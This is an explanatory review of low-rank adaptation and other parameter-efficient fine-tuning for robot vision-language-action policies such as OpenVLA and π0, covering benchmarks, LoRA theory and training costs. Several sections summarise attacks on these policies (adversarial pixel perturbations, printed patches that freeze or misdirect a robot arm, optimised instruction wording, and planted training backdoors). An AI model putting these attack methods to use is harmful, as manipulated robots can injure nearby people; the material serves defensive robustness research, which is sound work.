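# Low-Rank Adaptation and Other Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Robust Robot and Vision-Language Models

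## Robot policies built on vision-language models and how they are attacked

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put eggplant into pot". Developers make one by taking a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the Internet, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The earlier training helps the robot handle objects and phrasings that are missing from the recordings. But VLA policies still share a long-standing weakness of neural networks that process images. A change to the image that is too slight for a person to notice, or confined to one corner, can turn a correct robot movement into a badly wrong one.

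Most users have to train a policy further before it works on their own robot. They can update every weight, or freeze the pretrained weights and train a small set of added ones, most often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The second approach uses far fewer computing resources, and researchers are now studying whether it can also make a policy robust to manipulated images, changed conditions and tampered training data.

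### From camera frame to motor command

OpenVLA, an open-source policy with about 7 billion parameters, is a frequent target in attack studies. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a model with a visual encoder, a projector and a language model. The visual encoder receives one frame of 224 by 224 pixels from a camera that views the scene from outside. It consists of two pretrained networks: SigLIP, whose features capture what the objects are, and DINOv2, whose features keep more spatial detail. Each network turns the frame into 256 feature vectors, one for each small square tile of the image. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the model joins the two vectors for each tile end to end. The projector, a network of only a few layers, then maps the joined vectors into the space in which the language model represents words.

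The language backbone, Llama 2, processes the visual vectors and the words of the instruction as one sequence, then generates seven more tokens. These encode a small change in the gripper's position along three axes, a small rotation about three axes, and whether the gripper opens or closes. The developers divided the range of each number into 256 equal bins and replaced the 256 least used tokens in the backbone's vocabulary with one token per bin, so the model chooses a movement the same way it predicts the next word. After the robot moves, the camera takes another frame and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

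The other common design outputs continuous motor commands instead of action tokens. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) joins a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters to an action expert, a separate network of 300 million parameters that generates these commands by flow matching. In training, the expert receives a demonstrated sequence of 50 actions blended with random noise and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes ten short steps along its predicted directions, which produces 50 smooth actions at once and allows control at up to 50 commands a second. Current policies use both kinds of output, and most have backbones of 2 to 4 billion parameters, according to the overview in *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026).

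### Why each robot needs its own training, and what that costs

Robots differ in their arms, cameras and control rates, and a policy trained on one combination seldom works well on another without new examples. The simplest way to adapt a policy is full fine-tuning, which can update every parameter. After full fine-tuning on 10 to 150 demonstrations per task, OpenVLA controlled a Franka arm with at least 50% success on every task tested, which no rival method did. π0 required about 5 hours of recorded data for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the most complex. According to Black and colleagues, the broad, uneven pre-training data teaches the policy to recover from mistakes, and the smaller, carefully chosen fine-tuning data teaches it to do the task fluently.

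Full fine-tuning takes much less computation than the original training, but still too much for many laboratories. Training OpenVLA took 14 days on 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Fully fine-tuning it then took 5 to 15 hours per task on eight A100s and, at a batch size of 16, needed 163.3 GB of memory, more than a single A100 has. A user with several robots and a changing list of tasks has to repeat this process often, which explains the appeal of LoRA. Each fine-tuning run also changes the weights on which any earlier robustness depends.

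### How researchers count success

Most of the evidence comes from a simulator. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated household tasks for a robot arm to study how robots learn one task after another, with 50 human-steered demonstrations of each. Four suites of ten tasks have since become a standard test for VLA policies. In Spatial, the arm must put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their described location. In Object, each task involves a different item. In Goal, the objects and their places stay fixed, but what the arm must do with them changes. In Long, the tasks require more steps.

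An attempt succeeds when every condition of the goal is met in the simulator, for instance that a given object is inside a given container, and fails if time runs out first. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Clean success is this rate without an attack, and attacked success is the rate under one. Many attack papers instead report the failure rate, which is one minus the success rate.

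### Four threats

An attacker who can alter the image before it reaches the network may change every pixel, but only slightly. The limit is usually written as a fraction of 255, the number of brightness steps in each colour channel, so a limit of 4/255 allows each value to shift by up to four steps. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) brought success close to zero in some task suites within this limit, after only six rounds of optimisation.

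An adversarial patch attack is easier to carry out in a real room. The attacker changes only one small region of the image, filling it with an optimised pattern that can be printed on a sheet. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested a printed patch in the camera view of a Franka arm that was moving a slice of bread to a basket. The arm went to the position the attackers had chosen and stopped. It resumed when they removed the sheet and froze again when they put it back.

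Policies can also fail without an attacker. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the LIBERO tasks in seven ordinary ways: camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. The figures below are success rates in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions and, in its standard form, also uses a camera on the robot's wrist.

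| Policy | Clean | Camera | Start pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

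The wrist camera clearly helps when the outside camera moves. Fei and colleagues also credit π0's varied training data with making it more robust, but their results support this only partly. When the arm started from a different pose, π0 lost 87.6 points, more than any other policy they tested. The small effect of wording reflects a weakness, since OpenVLA-OFT had learned where to reach in each scene and made little use of the instruction. With the instruction left blank, it did about as well as before on the Object suite. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the arm usually went on to do the original task.

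That result does not hold for every model. The original OpenVLA lost about 50 points from rewording alone. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) optimised the wording of instructions to make a fine-tuned OpenVLA fail, and it failed in 79.23% of attempts on average. Their attack was white-box, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and gradients, whereas a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

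Newer policies are much more robust to ordinary shifts. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy called ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of LIBERO attempts and, without further training, in 80.03% of all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points above π0.5, the successor of π0. So the collapse shown in the table is specific to an older generation of models. But these benchmarks test accidental changes, and a high score is little evidence of robustness to changes optimised by an attacker.

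The last threat is a backdoor planted during training. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can give the policy a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, while its success rate without the trigger stays normal. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) cites BadVLA, a backdoor attack on VLA policies from NeurIPS 2025, among earlier attacks.

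### Adversarial training

The standard defence against manipulated inputs is to train on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its usual form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x an input, y the correct output, 𝒟 the data, and L the loss that training minimizes. For a robot policy, x would be the camera frame with its instruction, and y the demonstrated action. The set 𝒮 contains every perturbation δ that the attacker may use. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss under these worst-case perturbations.

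Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves the perturbed input in small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The sign function keeps this direction but discards the gradient's size, so every pixel moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has moved beyond the limit back within it. After a few rounds, the trainer feeds the perturbed images to the model and updates the weights as usual. With ten PGD steps, each update takes roughly eleven passes through the network instead of one, which adds a lot of computation for a model that already needs eight processors.

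The fast gradient sign method needs less computation than PGD because it takes a single large step. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) compares the two attacks on OpenVLA in SimplerEnv, another robot simulator, with a limit of 8/255 and 60 attempts per condition. The single step lowered success by 5 points on closing a drawer and 35 on opening one. It raised success by 6.7 points on moving one object near another, but that is only four attempts out of 60 and probably chance. Ten PGD steps lowered success on the same tasks by 20, 45 and 20 points, so a defence tested only against the single step would have looked better than it was. The comparison leaves out a fourth task, picking up a can, because the policy succeeded only 10% of the time without an attack and did better under attack. That clean success rate is too low to show how much harm an attack does.

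Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and kept arriving at similar losses. They conjectured that a model trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. Experiments support this conjecture well, but it covers only perturbations within the set 𝒮. A model trained against faint changes to all pixels has no guarantee against a patch, which changes a few pixels greatly, or a moved camera, which changes nearly all of them. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to be robust than to be accurate. This suggests that adding robustness through a small update could be difficult, though a frozen backbone of several billion parameters may already supply much of the capacity.

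Their results also show that measured robustness depends on the attacker's access to the model. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, their trained network classified 64% of images correctly under attacks made without access to it, but only 46% when the attacker could use the network's gradients. An attack optimised against the defended model itself is called an adaptive attack. Replaying old attack images against a new defence mostly shows that the model has changed, so a success rate under attack means little without knowing which model the attack was built on.

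### OpenVLA under adversarial patches

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked four undefended versions of OpenVLA in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, published at ICCV in 2025. Each version was fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite, and they ran 500 attempts per suite. They placed every adversarial patch where it hid neither the objects nor the robot.

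Attacking a robot is slightly more complicated because neighbouring action bins differ by only about 0.007, so a patch that pushes the prediction into the next bin hardly alters the movement. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote attack objectives based on motion. Their action-discrepancy attack pushes chosen action values towards the far end of their range, and their position-aware attack turns the gripper away from its correct direction. A third, targeted attack forces chosen parts of the action to a fixed value. During optimisation, they randomly sheared and rotated the patch so that it would still work from different viewing angles.

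They made some patches using the policy for the Long suite and others using the general OpenVLA model and real-robot recordings from the BridgeData V2 dataset, then tested both kinds on all four suites. The table gives the failure rates (%) for attacks on the three position numbers.

| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
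| Patch of random noise | 28.8 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
| Position-aware, made on BridgeData V2 | 95.6 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 72.8 | 70.7 |
| Position-aware, made on Long | 96.2 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 89.7 |
| Action-discrepancy, made on either | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Random noise in the same place did little harm on average, so the pattern matters, not only the presence of a strange object. The last row is more surprising because a patch made on a different model, from photographs of real kitchens and tables, made every attempt in the simulator fail. An ordinary attack that only seeks a wrong token did nearly as well when the attackers made it on the Long policy, causing 99.5% of attempts to fail. The robot-specific objective helped mainly when the patch had to work on a model it was not made for.

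The attack was weaker on a real UR10e arm with one fixed camera than in simulation. Over 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, it succeeded a little more than 43% of the time, which is still high for a printed pattern. Wang and colleagues saw the same erratic movements as in simulation, which could injure someone nearby.

Later attacks needed less access to the model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, black-box patches made OpenVLA fail in 86.0% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 39.5% for a harmless patch. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used only the visual encoder, without access to the language backbone or action output, and raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by about 74.7 points over the clean condition.

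## How a low-rank update works and what it can express

To make a policy resist patches like these, developers have to change its weights, and LoRA restricts the changes that training can make. Most of the weights in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language backbones and visual encoders, sit in large matrices. Some of these belong to attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the sequence. The rest belong to multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each position separately. In both, a layer multiplies its input, a vector x, by a weight matrix W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping W₀ fixed and training a separate correction:

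$$h = W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. A compresses the k input numbers into r numbers, and B expands those into d outputs. The rank r is usually far smaller than d or k, and α is a constant the developer sets before training. BA has the same dimensions as W₀, but its output depends on the input only through those r numbers. The update can therefore change the layer's output along at most r independent directions of the input, and any part of the input orthogonal to them is processed as it was before.

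A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the width of the Llama 2 backbone in OpenVLA, has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning trains all of them. At rank 32, the matrices A and B each hold 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 values, so LoRA trains 262,144, or one sixty-fourth as many. This count grows in proportion to the rank, so at rank 2,048 LoRA would train as many values as full fine-tuning, but its update would still be limited to half the maximum rank of 4,096.

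### How the two matrices learn

Hu and colleagues fill A with random Gaussian numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, and training starts from exactly the pretrained model. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix, which full fine-tuning would use directly. The chain rule gives the gradients for the two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,GA^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}G$$

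Since B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero and the first step changes only B. Later steps change both matrices. If both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) identifies this starting point as a saddle point. Starting with a random B and a zero A preserves the pretrained model just as well, but leads to different training behaviour in wide networks.

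With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate η, one step changes the product by approximately

$$-\eta\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\left(GA^{\top}A+BB^{\top}G\right)$$

He, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive this in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* and compare LoRA to a gradient compressor. At the first step the second term is zero, so the layer receives only the part of the full gradient that acts on r randomly chosen input directions. Later, A turns towards directions that reduce the loss. Most trainers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient separately, so the formula is only a guide to real runs.

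Because B starts at zero, changes to A hardly affect the output early in training, and the effective learning rate rises as B grows. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and somewhat higher for short runs. The factor 1/r is meant to keep the size of the update roughly constant when a developer changes the rank. With this factor, runs with different ranks had nearly identical early learning curves in the company's experiments.

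After training, a developer can merge the correction into the frozen matrix by computing W₀ + (α/r)BA once. The merged layer has the same size and speed as the original. Subtracting the correction restores W₀, so one copy of the base model can switch between updates for different tasks. An unmerged adapter can be kept as a small separate file, but it adds two small multiplications to each adapted layer every time the model runs.

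### What other methods train

Bottleneck adapters, which predate LoRA, add a pair of small layers inside each transformer block. The first layer narrows the features and the second widens them again, with a nonlinear function in between. That function prevents the adapter from being merged into the existing weights, so the model has to compute it on every forward pass. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on GPT-2 medium, a small language model. With a single short input, a forward pass took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the design. With 16 longer inputs at once, adapters added 5.0% or 8.4% to the time. A robot policy usually processes one frame at a time, where the relative delay is larger.

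Prompt tuning keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the vectors of a few extra tokens added to the input. These vectors influence the output only through attention, and they take up space in the sequence. Prefix tuning trains such vectors at every layer. Other methods train some of the model's existing parameters. Bias-only tuning adjusts the constants that layers add to their outputs. Normalisation-layer tuning adjusts the scale and shift that a normalisation layer applies to each feature after bringing the features into a common range, a total of 8,192 values for a layer of width 4,096. It can strengthen or weaken individual features, but it cannot mix them as a change to a weight matrix can.

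Hu and colleagues compared most of these on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. WikiSQL requires turning a question into a database query, and MultiNLI requires judging whether one sentence follows from another. The scores are accuracy in per cent, and they typically varied between runs by about 0.5 points on WikiSQL and 0.1 on MultiNLI.

| Method | What it trains | Trained values (millions) | WikiSQL | MultiNLI |
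|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | 175,255.8 | 73.8 | 89.5 |
| Bias-only tuning | Constants added to outputs | 14.2 | 71.3 | 91.0 |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors of extra input tokens | 3.2 | 63.1 | 88.6 |
| Prefix tuning | Extra vectors at every layer | 20.2 | 70.1 | 89.5 |
| Bottleneck adapters | Small added layers | 40.1 | 73.2 | 91.5 |
| LoRA | A and B | 37.7 | 74.0 | 91.6 |

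LoRA and the larger adapters perform almost equally well here, and prompt tuning is clearly worse on WikiSQL. LoRA's main advantage over adapters was that it added no inference delay.

Dozens of variants of LoRA have followed. LoRA-FA, as *LoRA-DA* (2025) describes it, freezes A at its random initial values and trains only B, which halves the number of trained values. VeRA shares one fixed random pair of matrices among all layers and trains only two vectors of scaling factors per layer. At rank 32, that makes 4,128 trained values for the example layer instead of 262,144. DoRA separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, applies the low-rank update to the direction, and trains the lengths directly. Few of these changes seem to affect accuracy much. He et al. ran more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on language and image tasks, and plain LoRA with a well-chosen learning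 rate matched or beat most of them.

### The directions an update cannot reach

How easily an attacker can disturb a network depends partly on how much each layer amplifies small changes in its input. The singular values of a layer's weight matrix measure this amplification. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the stretch factors. The largest, σ₁, is the layer's worst-case gain, meaning that a change to the input can come out at most σ₁ times as large.

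A low-rank update can only lower this gain so far. For every update Δ of rank at most r,

$$\sigma_1(W_0+\Delta)\;\ge\;\sigma_{r+1}(W_0)$$

The proof starts from the r + 1 strongest axes of W₀, which span a space with r + 1 dimensions. Δ has rank at most r, so it maps some nonzero input in that space to zero. W₀ amplifies that input by at least σ_{r+1}, and so does W₀ + Δ. An update that cancels the r strongest stretches reaches this limit, leaving σ_{r+1} as the largest stretch. This result is part of the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem.

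Suppose a layer has singular values 10, 8, 6 and 1. A rank-1 update can cancel the stretch of 10 and leave a worst-case gain of 8. A rank-2 update can lower the gain to 6 at best, regardless of training time or data, and a rank-3 update can lower it to 1. If an attacker shifts the input by 0.1 along the third axis, the output moves by 0.6 after the best rank-2 update and by at most 0.1 after the best rank-3 update. For the layer of width 4,096, a rank-32 update can at best lower the gain to the 33rd singular value, which is a large improvement if a few axes dominate the matrix but almost none if many are about equally strong.

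This example covers one linear layer, and a deep network can get around the limit in several ways. Two layers can each remove some of the high-gain directions. Suppose two copies of the layer above are applied in sequence with their axes aligned. A rank-2 update to the first can remove the directions with gains 10 and 8, and a rank-2 update to the second can remove the direction with gain 6. The largest gain through both is then 1, which neither layer could reach alone at that rank. The nonlinear functions between layers can also have flat regions, and a small update that moves a neuron into one blocks a disturbance without lowering any singular value. Finally, an attacker who can only alter pixels may be unable to produce the worst input for a layer deep inside the network.

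Depth can also increase a network's sensitivity. If both layers keep a gain of 6 along the same axis, the combined gain is 36, and each further layer with the same gain along that axis multiplies it by 6 again. Nonlinear functions make a network sensitive to different directions for different images, and one fixed set of r directions may not cover them all. Removing a sensitive direction may also remove information that the robot needs.

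The limit does not apply to methods that rescale a whole matrix. In the example, the scales in a normalisation layer could multiply all the outputs by 0.1, which would lower the gains to 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. This would also shrink the useful signal as much as the disturbance. *FullLoRA* (2024) reports that plain LoRA has difficulty approximating the weights that full adversarial training reaches, and combines LoRA with a normalisation layer.

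In ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA seems to add strong directions more than it removes them. Hu and colleagues examined a rank-4 update to one of GPT-3's attention matrices. Within the directions that the update changed, the frozen matrix had a Frobenius norm (the square root of the summed squared entries) of only 0.32, compared with 21.67 within its own four strongest directions. The update itself had a norm of 6.91, so it had built up directions that the pretrained model barely used rather than cancelling its strongest ones.

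Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B and the smaller language model RoBERTa. After LoRA training, the weight matrices contained strong new axes, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the pretrained ones. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any. In Llama 2, they appeared at ranks up to 256 but were absent at rank 2,048 after training on mathematics. When the researchers weakened these axes after training, the models recovered much of their lost ability to predict ordinary text and lost little performance on the new task. The study did not test attacks on the models, but a disturbance can grow along a strong new axis. LoRA can also suppress directions instead, and adversarial training favors updates that do so.

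### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Low rank has limited LoRA less on language tasks than the parameter counts might suggest. Researchers at Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately for each condition. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. On larger datasets, low-rank runs fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank, as if the adapter had reached its capacity. In some settings, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

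The choice of which layers to adapt also matters. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and many later users did the same. In the 2025 experiments, attention-only LoRA did clearly worse than LoRA on the MLP blocks, even when ranks were chosen to give both about 250 million trained values. Adding attention to the MLP adapters brought no further gain. A poor LoRA result can therefore come from the choice of layers rather than a rank that is too low.

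In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a score for each attempt, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to how little information the scores provide. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives about 320,000 bits if each attempt yields about one bit. Rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama trains 3 million values. The argument does not carry over to adversarial training on demonstrations, where every image comes with a full target action and the attack keeps producing new images.

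Larger tests since then show a small but steady advantage for full fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on data from four customers of Baseten, the company they work for. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA at rank 64 achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3.1% to 12.6% of the parameters. The gap was smaller for larger models. Rank 8 was measurably worse than rank 64, rank 32 was nearly as good, and rank 128 gave almost no further improvement. All the training examples had passed the customer's own evaluation, so they contained few contradictions. Messier data might need more capacity.

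The learning rate explains some of the disagreement in earlier work. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, an even wider gap than Thinking Machines had reported. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) first compared the two methods on classifying unsafe prompts, with inconclusive results. It then tuned the learning rate for each method and repeated the test with 15 random seeds per method. LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, close enough to count as equivalent. Tuning raised LoRA's score by 1.88 points and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.56. An experiment that uses the same rate for both methods will usually put one of them at a disadvantage.

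LoRA and full fine-tuning can also have similar average effects but change individual scores differently. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) compares rank-32 LoRA with full fine-tuning across combinations of tasks and languages, including some that the training did not target. The two methods differed by only about 0.04 percentage points on average, but scores moved in the same direction under both in only about 67% of cases. The comparison was small, and some of the disagreement is probably noise around changes close to zero. Still, a result from one method on the target task is weak evidence of how the other method would affect other tasks.

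Similarly, Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026), in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that full fine-tuning changed π0's weights in many hundreds of directions, yet LoRA at rank 32 did about as well on their robot assembly tasks. These studies all test whether LoRA can learn a task from ordinary data. Hu and colleagues expected it to fall short when the new task is far from the pretraining, such as a language the model has never seen. Resisting an attacker who searches for the remaining weak directions might be such a case.

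### What LoRA saves in adversarial training

LoRA most clearly saves memory during training. For each value it trains, Adam stores the gradient and two running averages, usually 12 bytes in all. For the example layer, that comes to about 201 MB with full fine-tuning and 3 MB with rank-32 LoRA, on top of the weights. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to reduce the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. For π0, Ferchau and colleagues estimate a reduction from 36.2 to 10.8 GiB, not counting activations, the intermediate results kept for the backward pass.

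Storage shrinks even more. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take about 35 TB, while one copy with a hundred rank-4 adapters takes about 354 GB. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 small robot policies took 135.5 MB as full copies and 9.5 MB as one base policy with rank-8 adapters.

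The saving in computation is smaller and nearly disappears in adversarial training. Thinking Machines counts the multiplications for a square matrix of width N. Full fine-tuning needs N² for the forward pass, N² to carry the gradient back to the layer's input, and N² for the gradient of the weights, or 3N² in total. LoRA skips the last N² but adds 6Nr for A and B, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. For the example layer, this is about 68% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

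An attack step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the image, both through the whole frozen network, but it does not need the gradient of the weights. The computation per layer is 2N² under full fine-tuning and 2N² + 4Nr under LoRA. Ten attack steps and one weight update therefore take 23N² under full fine-tuning and 22N² + 46Nr under LoRA. In the example layer, LoRA's saving falls from 32% to about 3%. In a layer of width 768, common in smaller visual encoders, LoRA at rank 32 would take about 4% more computation than full fine-tuning. A trainer could avoid most of this overhead by merging the update into the weights before the attack steps, which would add a matrix product per layer for each batch.

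By the same count, adversarial training with ten attack steps takes nearly eight times as much compute as ordinary full fine-tuning, somewhat less than the number of passes alone would imply. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the figure at nine. LoRA does not remove this multiplier.

LoRA's measured savings are smaller than its parameter count suggests. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports memory use and step time for adversarially training ViT-B, an image transformer, on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Full training used 6.551 GiB of memory and took 1.118 seconds per step. Rank-32 LoRA used 6.129 GiB, only 6% less, because activations took up most of the memory. Each step took 1.629 seconds, 46% longer. The extra multiplications are too few to explain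 this delay, which probably comes from the overhead of running two more small operations in every layer. He et al. also warn that LoRA adds noticeable computation on a single GPU, although it can speed up training spread over many machines by reducing the data they exchange. In a model with billions of parameters, optimiser memory is a larger share of the total, so LoRA should save a larger fraction of memory there than it did on ViT-B.

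LoRA can also need more weight updates than full fine-tuning. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), LoRA needed 1.56 times as many updates at rank 8, and 1.13 times as many at rank 64, to bring a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to the same stage. Each condition had a single run, so the ratios are rough. In this ordinary training, LoRA still used slightly less computation in total because each update took less. With ten attack steps before every update, a LoRA update takes almost as much computation as a full fine-tuning update, so needing 56% more of them would raise the total by about half.

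Trainers can reduce the multiplier by changing the attack procedure. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) proposes computing the gradients for the weights and the image in the same backward pass. The trainer repeats each batch several times in a row, improving the perturbation while updating the weights, and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor. With LoRA, each shared pass would still run through the frozen network, but there would be far fewer passes.

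## Which parts of a robot policy can be adapted at low rank

If a policy cannot learn a new task from clean demonstrations through a low-rank update, it is unlikely to learn to resist an attacker that way. Ordinary task training is therefore a useful first check, and LoRA does better on it in some components of a policy than in others.

The 2024 OpenVLA paper compared six ways of fine-tuning the model for a Franka arm at a table, with 33 attempts per method. The tests used a slightly smaller version of the model with SigLIP as its only visual encoder. The LoRA runs placed adapters on every linear layer, including those in the encoder. "Sandwich" fine-tuning trained the encoder, the token embeddings and the last layer of the language backbone.

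| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Memory at batch size 16 (GB) | Success ± standard error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7,188.1 | 163.3 | 69.7 ± 7.2 |
| Last layer and embeddings only | 465.1 | 51.4 | 30.3 ± 6.1 |
| All but the visual encoder | 6,760.4 | 156.2 | 47.0 ± 6.9 |
| Sandwich | 914.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 ± 7.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 97.6 | 59.7 | 68.2 ± 7.5 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 195.2 | 60.5 | 68.2 ± 7.8 |

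At rank 32, LoRA trained 1.4% of the parameters and came within 1.5 points of full fine-tuning. Freezing only the encoder lowered performance by about 23 points, although training could still change 94% of the weights. So the encoder had to change, and a rank-32 change seemed to be enough. But with 33 attempts per method, the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is uncertain by about 20 points either way. The developers tested only two ranks and one placement, so it is unclear how low the rank could go or which components needed the adapters.

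### π0 on an assembly bench

Ferchau and colleagues studied both questions with π0 and a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints. A camera on the upper arm and a stereo camera on the wrist provided three images at a time. The four tasks were inserting a bolt into a round hole, inserting a bolt into a hexagonal recess, picking the right bolt from a tray of others, and pressing a bearing into its housing. The researchers recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, about five and a half hours in total.

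They tried ranks 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, with adapters on the attention and MLP layers of the language backbone and the action expert. They ran each configuration 20 times per task on the real arm and scored it by average task progress, the mean share of a task's sub-goals that the arm completed.

| What training could change | Trained parameters (millions) | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|
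| Every weight | 3,238 | 0.76 |
| Encoder in full, rank-32 LoRA on the rest | 496 | 0.74 |
| LoRA on the encoder, rank-32 LoRA on the rest | 91 | 0.43 |
| Encoder frozen, rank-32 LoRA on the rest | 81 | 0.14 |
| Action expert in full, all else frozen | 315 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.00 |

The claim that LoRA matches full fine-tuning is based on the progress score of 0.74 in the second row, but the encoder was trained in full in that run and accounts for about 415 million of the 496 million trained parameters. Using adapters on the encoder instead saved about 3.8 GiB of memory for weights and optimiser states, but progress fell to 0.43.

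In the other two components, the rank made little difference. All eight LoRA configurations with a fully trained encoder scored between 0.65 and 0.74, with the best at rank 32. Ferchau and colleagues warn that this plateau may be partly due to the scaling factor α/r, which can slow learning at high ranks.

They also conclude that the language backbone has to change, but their experiment cannot show this. They froze the backbone only together with the encoder, and freezing the encoder alone had already reduced progress to 0.14.

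LoRA may have failed on the encoder because the adapters learned too slowly, rather than because their rank was too low. Every run used the same learning-rate schedule, with a peak of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. In the language-model studies described earlier, the best learning rate for LoRA was 10 to 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

### What 20 attempts per task can detect

Twenty attempts at one task give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. A policy that succeeds in 15 of them could have a true success rate between about 53% and 89%. Pooling the four tasks gives 80 attempts, and partial credit makes each attempt more informative than a pass or fail. The 95% intervals were ±0.07 for full fine-tuning and ±0.08 for the best LoRA configuration.

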